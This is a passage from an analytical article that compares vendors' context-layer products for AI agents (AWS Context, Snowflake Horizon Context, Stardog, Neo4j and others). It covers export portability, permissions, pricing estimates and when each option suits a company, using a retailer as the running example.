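Shimmin counts the Iceberg export in AWS's favor and advises companies to demand open formats. Caylent is more doubtful, because a customer can move the Iceberg metadata but AWS still runs the software that infers relationships, searches the graph and learns from agents. These views are compatible, because a customer can own a copy of the graph's contents and still depend on AWS to make them useful.

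Suppose the retailer leaves AWS Context after two years. It should expect something like this, though only a test can settle the uncertain entries:

| Part | Can the retailer take it? | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions, such as the two versions of net revenue | Probably | Attach them to the right columns again |
| Approved join paths | Probably | Convert them to the new product's format |
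| Rejected join paths | Uncertain | Reject the same mistakes again |
| Rankings learned from agents' use | Uncertain | Let the new product build its own |
| Inference and search software | No | Use the new product's |
| IAM and Lake Formation permissions | Only as a record of who had access | Write equivalent rules in the new product |

Rejected join paths are easy to overlook in an export. The retailer's steward rejected a join between customer numbers and order numbers after discovering that they match only by coincidence. If the export leaves out that decision, the next product may propose the same join, and a new steward may approve it.

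Losing the learned rankings may do little harm, since agents may have used a wrong path more often than the right one. The retailer could keep the rankings that a steward has checked and discard the rest.

Iceberg also solves only part of the conversion problem. It defines how software reads a table's rows and columns but not what the rows mean. A row might record that node 17 has a type 4 relation to node 52. Any Iceberg tool can open that row, but another context layer also needs the definition of type 4, which in this case is "refers to". Ontology standards define more of that meaning. Stardog's Designer, for example, saves its models in Turtle, a standard format for graphs, and HKU SPACE AI Hub reports that customers can export them to other graph software, including Amazon Neptune. Stardog can also export its links between databases and business terms in a standard format. Rules written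 in Stardog's own rule language would probably still need rewriting.

Before relying on the export, the retailer could add a definition, approve one join and reject another, then open the Iceberg tables in another vendor's software and check for all three. If the definition appears without its link to a column, the export contains a glossary but not a usable graph.

Transferring the retailer's 1 TB database out of S3 would cost about $83, at $0.09 per GB after the first 100 GB, which are free. Staff time would cost more. If each of 20 agents needs four hours of changes and testing, the work would take 80 hours. MCP gives the agents a standard way to call the new service, but that service's tools may have different names and return answers in a different format.

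The agreements between departments also took many hours, and the retailer can protect them easily. It should keep an up-to-date record in its own files of each definition, who owns it and why it was chosen. Then sales and finance won't have to renegotiate the definition of net revenue if the company changes its software.

### Snowflake's context layer

Snowflake's data platform runs on AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Snowflake announced its context layer, Horizon Context, on 2 June 2026, about two weeks before AWS introduced AWS Context. Horizon Context keeps business definitions in semantic views, which describe measures and relationships in the terms staff use.

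A data team can write these views or let software draft them. Snowflake says its Semantic View Autopilot can generate a view from existing SQL, Tableau or Power BI files. If the retailer's finance dashboard already calculates net revenue, the draft could start from that formula. The draft would also copy any mistake in the dashboard, so someone in finance would have to check it.

Snowflake added to this in November (Dotson, 2026, *Snowflake expands agentic AI platform with business context and governance tools*). One addition, Business Ontology, addresses the retailer's problem directly. The responsible department approves a definition, and Snowflake links it to the relevant data and calculation for all agents and analysis tools to use (최, 2026, *업무 맥락 이해하는 AI 에이전트"⋯스노우플레이크, 기업용 에이전트 기능 고도화*). The retailer should check that one term can have two approved versions, because its sales and finance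 figures are both valid.

Another addition, Cortex AI Gateway, tracks which data and tools each agent uses and what it costs. It can also restrict an agent's actions. Christian Kleinerman, who leads product development at Snowflake, told reporters that people should review and approve agents' changes to important data pipelines.

Horizon Context can collect metadata from outside Snowflake, but buyers need to check which sources it supports. In June, Atlan's *What is Snowflake Horizon Context?* listed five connectors in private preview, for PostgreSQL, SQL Server, Tableau, Power BI and dbt. With those five, the retailer might be able to connect its Aurora PostgreSQL database but not its orders in DynamoDB. Snowflake may have added connectors since then, and Atlan sells a competing product.

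Snowflake also uses query and access logs to measure each table's popularity, which it treats as a sign that people can trust the table. This helps when dozens of tables look alike and most staff use the right one. At the retailer, popularity would favor the sales table, so an approved definition would have to take priority.

Snowflake's planned Cortex Sense service would gather context automatically from past queries, data transformation models and existing business metrics. Snowflake says customers won't have to maintain it as a separate system. That would save work, but as with AWS's learned rankings, it's unclear what a customer could take to another provider.

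Snowflake argues that users can bypass the permissions in a separate context layer by querying the tables directly, but can't bypass Horizon Context because it enforces its rules in the database engine. This is an advantage for tables in Snowflake, but it doesn't fully extend to the retailer's Aurora database, where anyone with a direct login can run a query that never passes through Snowflake.

Snowflake has made its data easier to use elsewhere. Since February 2026, other query engines, such as Apache Spark (Snowflake, 2026), have been able to read Snowflake-managed Iceberg tables under the customer's existing Snowflake roles and policies. To share definitions with other vendors' products, Snowflake supports Open Semantic Interchange, a metadata standard backed by more than 50 companies. A retailer considering both products should ask whether AWS Context can import definitions in that format.

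Snowflake's product page gives no price for Horizon Context. It also marks several features with an asterisk, including Semantic Studio, the tool for writing definitions. Atlan listed Semantic Studio as a private preview in June. A buyer should get the current status of each feature in writing, along with the cost of running queries through it.

### AWS as both competitor and supplier

AWS competes with Snowflake and Databricks, but AWS Context can read both companies' catalogs in preview. AWS also sells Snowflake the computing power that runs part of its platform. Futurum's *Snowflake Summit 2026* identifies a structural tension in Snowflake's plan to build a layer for agents on top of three clouds, because the cloud companies can sell their own agent tools to the same customers.

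These arrangements help customers who have data in several places. The retailer could leave its European orders in Snowflake and still include them in an AWS graph. But each vendor benefits from holding the definitions, because the agents that use them will be harder to move to another vendor.

If the retailer uses both products, it should edit each definition in only one of them and copy the text to the other. It should also test whether agents report that information is missing when a catalog connection stops working.

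### Databricks, Microsoft and Google Cloud

Databricks keeps its permissions, lineage and descriptions in Unity Catalog. In 2025 it introduced metric views, which store the formula for a measure in that catalog so different tools can use it. Its question-answering product, Genie, also accepts instructions from a company's data team. A company that already runs most of its analysis in Databricks could define net revenue there without first building a graph in AWS. SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake, Databricks and the model makers* (2026) describes Snowflake and Databricks as also competing with the AI model makers, over both the software people use to direct agents and the systems behind it.

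Databricks can query some outside databases in place, but a company should test the exact combination it needs. An agent might be able to read an Aurora table even though Databricks has no record of the rules that apply to that table.

Microsoft introduced Fabric IQ in November 2025. It adds an ontology to Fabric, the company's data platform, and works with data in OneLake, Fabric's central store. OneLake can refer to files in Amazon S3 without copying them. Many companies have years of definitions in Power BI, and Microsoft can use these definitions as a starting point. Those companies' choice may depend more on where staff already maintain the formulas for their reports than on where the tables are stored.

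Google Cloud splits the context layer between a data catalog with a business glossary and Looker, its reporting product. Analysts define measures and relationships in Looker's modeling language, and Looker turns requests into SQL. An agent that queries Looker for net revenue therefore uses the company's formula instead of writing its own. This prevents some mistakes but limits the agent to measures that analysts have defined.

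Anyone comparing these three with AWS should use the same trial for all four. The trial could include a question that requires a table from each platform, a definition that two departments dispute and a column the user isn't allowed to see. Each vendor should also price the trial, including storage, queries and any copying between clouds.

### Stardog, Starburst and Neo4j

Independent vendors such as Stardog have less reason to favor one cloud. Stardog leaves data in its original databases. A modeler defines the concepts in a visual tool, which can also draft a first version of the model from table schemas. In the retail example from HKU SPACE AI Hub, the complete model has about 10 classes and 30 properties, so a small ontology can be enough for a first project.

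Permissions need more planning. Stardog handles row-level restrictions by dividing a source into separate parts of the graph, each with its own access rules. If the retailer has 12 sales regions and keeps personal details apart from other customer data, one table could need 24 parts. A script could create them, but someone would still have to check that each user sees the right ones.

Agents can query Stardog directly or through its MCP server. The server requires access to Stardog's Voicebox API, so a buyer should arrange that access before designing an agent that uses the server.

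Starburst, which announced its context layer in November 2026, built its business on Trino, an open-source engine that queries many kinds of database in place. Trino suits a company that can't move its data into one platform. But a query across several systems may have to wait for the slowest one, and each system has to be running. Timing its ten most common questions during its busiest hour would show the company how long such queries take.

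Neo4j, by contrast, stores the graph in its own database. Its Context Engine was in private preview in October 2026, so most companies couldn't yet use it, but Neo4j Aura Agent has been available since early 2026. Blumenfeld's *Graph-driven AI for all* says customers of AuraDB, Neo4j's hosted database, can build an agent from an ontology and put it on a hosted MCP server with one click. Neo4j offered Aura Agent free in February 2026.

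A graph database works well for questions that follow many connections, such as which customers bought machines with parts from the same faulty batch. But the retailer would have to load those connections into AuraDB and keep them current. It would also have to recreate the permissions from its original databases. The table compares the products by the same questions:

| | AWS Context | Snowflake Horizon Context | Stardog | Neo4j Aura Agent |
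|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data must be | Supported AWS services; Snowflake and Databricks catalogs in preview | Snowflake, with metadata from some outside sources | Databases that Stardog can query in place | AuraDB |
| Who writes the definitions | Software infers relationships; stewards approve them and add rules | Data teams, with drafts from software | A modeler, with an optional draft from software | The customer designs the graph; software uses its ontology to build the agent |
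| How agents connect | Search API or MCP | MCP or Snowflake's own agents | Direct queries or MCP | Hosted MCP server |
| How permissions carry over | Agents inherit the user's IAM permissions | Snowflake applies its existing roles and policies | Administrators set access to parts of the graph | The customer sets them in AuraDB |
| Status | Generally available, with some previews | Varies by feature | In use on AWS; confirm the status of each feature | Generally available |
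| Price | Free graph creation and storage for supported services; ask about queries | Ask for a quote | Ask for a quote | Free in February 2026; ask for the current price |

### Salesforce with Informatica

In November 2025, Salesforce bought Informatica, which makes data catalogs and software that matches records from different systems, for about $8 billion. The matching software could establish in advance that the legal name in a contract and the trading name in the sales system both belong to Harbor Hotels.

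Salesforce's Data 360 can combine customer data with records from outside systems, some of which it can read without copying their data. This makes it a natural choice for sales and support agents that already work in Salesforce, but a less obvious one for an agent that predicts machine failures from factory sensors, since little of that work involves customer records.

Buyers should ask to see the two companies' products handle one request together. For example, a support agent could look up Lina's coffee machine in Salesforce, match Harbor Hotels to its legal name through Informatica and find its contract. The trial should use the account of someone with limited permissions, because each product may have its own access rules.

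### Which choice suits which company

**If most of a company's data is in AWS**, AWS Context is the sensible product to try first. The company can build the graph without a storage charge, and its agents can use existing permissions. It should start with the tables behind its most disputed terms and measure query costs before connecting every agent. If important documents are in S3 or SharePoint, the trial should include them, because their costs are less certain.

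**If the data is spread over several clouds,** the company should first count which platforms its agents' questions need data from. If 80 of 100 recent questions need only Snowflake, 15 need only AWS and five need both, Snowflake's layer would probably be the better starting point. An analyst could handle the mixed questions until their number grows. If 60 of the 100 need data from several platforms, a product that queries each source in place, such as Stardog or Starburst, is worth trying.

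Transfer charges alone probably won't determine which context layer a company chooses. If its agents outside AWS read 50 GB a day from S3, the charge is about $126 a month. At 5 TB a day, it would be more than $10,000 a month, and the company should consider moving either the data or the agents.

**A company that already has a mature semantic layer** should keep it and connect its agents to it through MCP or another supported interface. Replacing definitions that finance has checked for years with newly inferred ones would create work and risk. AWS Context could still help with documents and operational tables that the existing layer doesn't cover. The company can test this by using its graph only for questions the existing layer can't answer.

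**A small firm with one agent and a few tables** probably needs only written instructions. Adding a 600-token page to each of 100 questions a day uses 1.8 million tokens a month, which would cost $5.40 at an assumed $3 per million. The owner can read the whole page in a few minutes and correct it when a rule changes.

Several agents can share one instruction file, so a firm doesn't need a graph as soon as it adds a second agent. At ten minutes per edit, six rule changes a month would take 20 hours if 20 agents each had their own copy, but one hour if they shared a file.

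The file becomes less practical as the number of tables grows. In the Cube researchers' experiment, the document for 25 tables had about 9,000 characters. At the same level of detail, 1,000 tables would need about 360,000 characters, or 90,000 tokens. Sending the whole file with each of 2,000 questions a day would cost $540 a day at the same assumed price, before any discount for repeated text. The firm could first divide the file by subject and load only the relevant part. A context layer becomes worth testing when people can no longer tell which part an agent will need, or when different users must see different rules.
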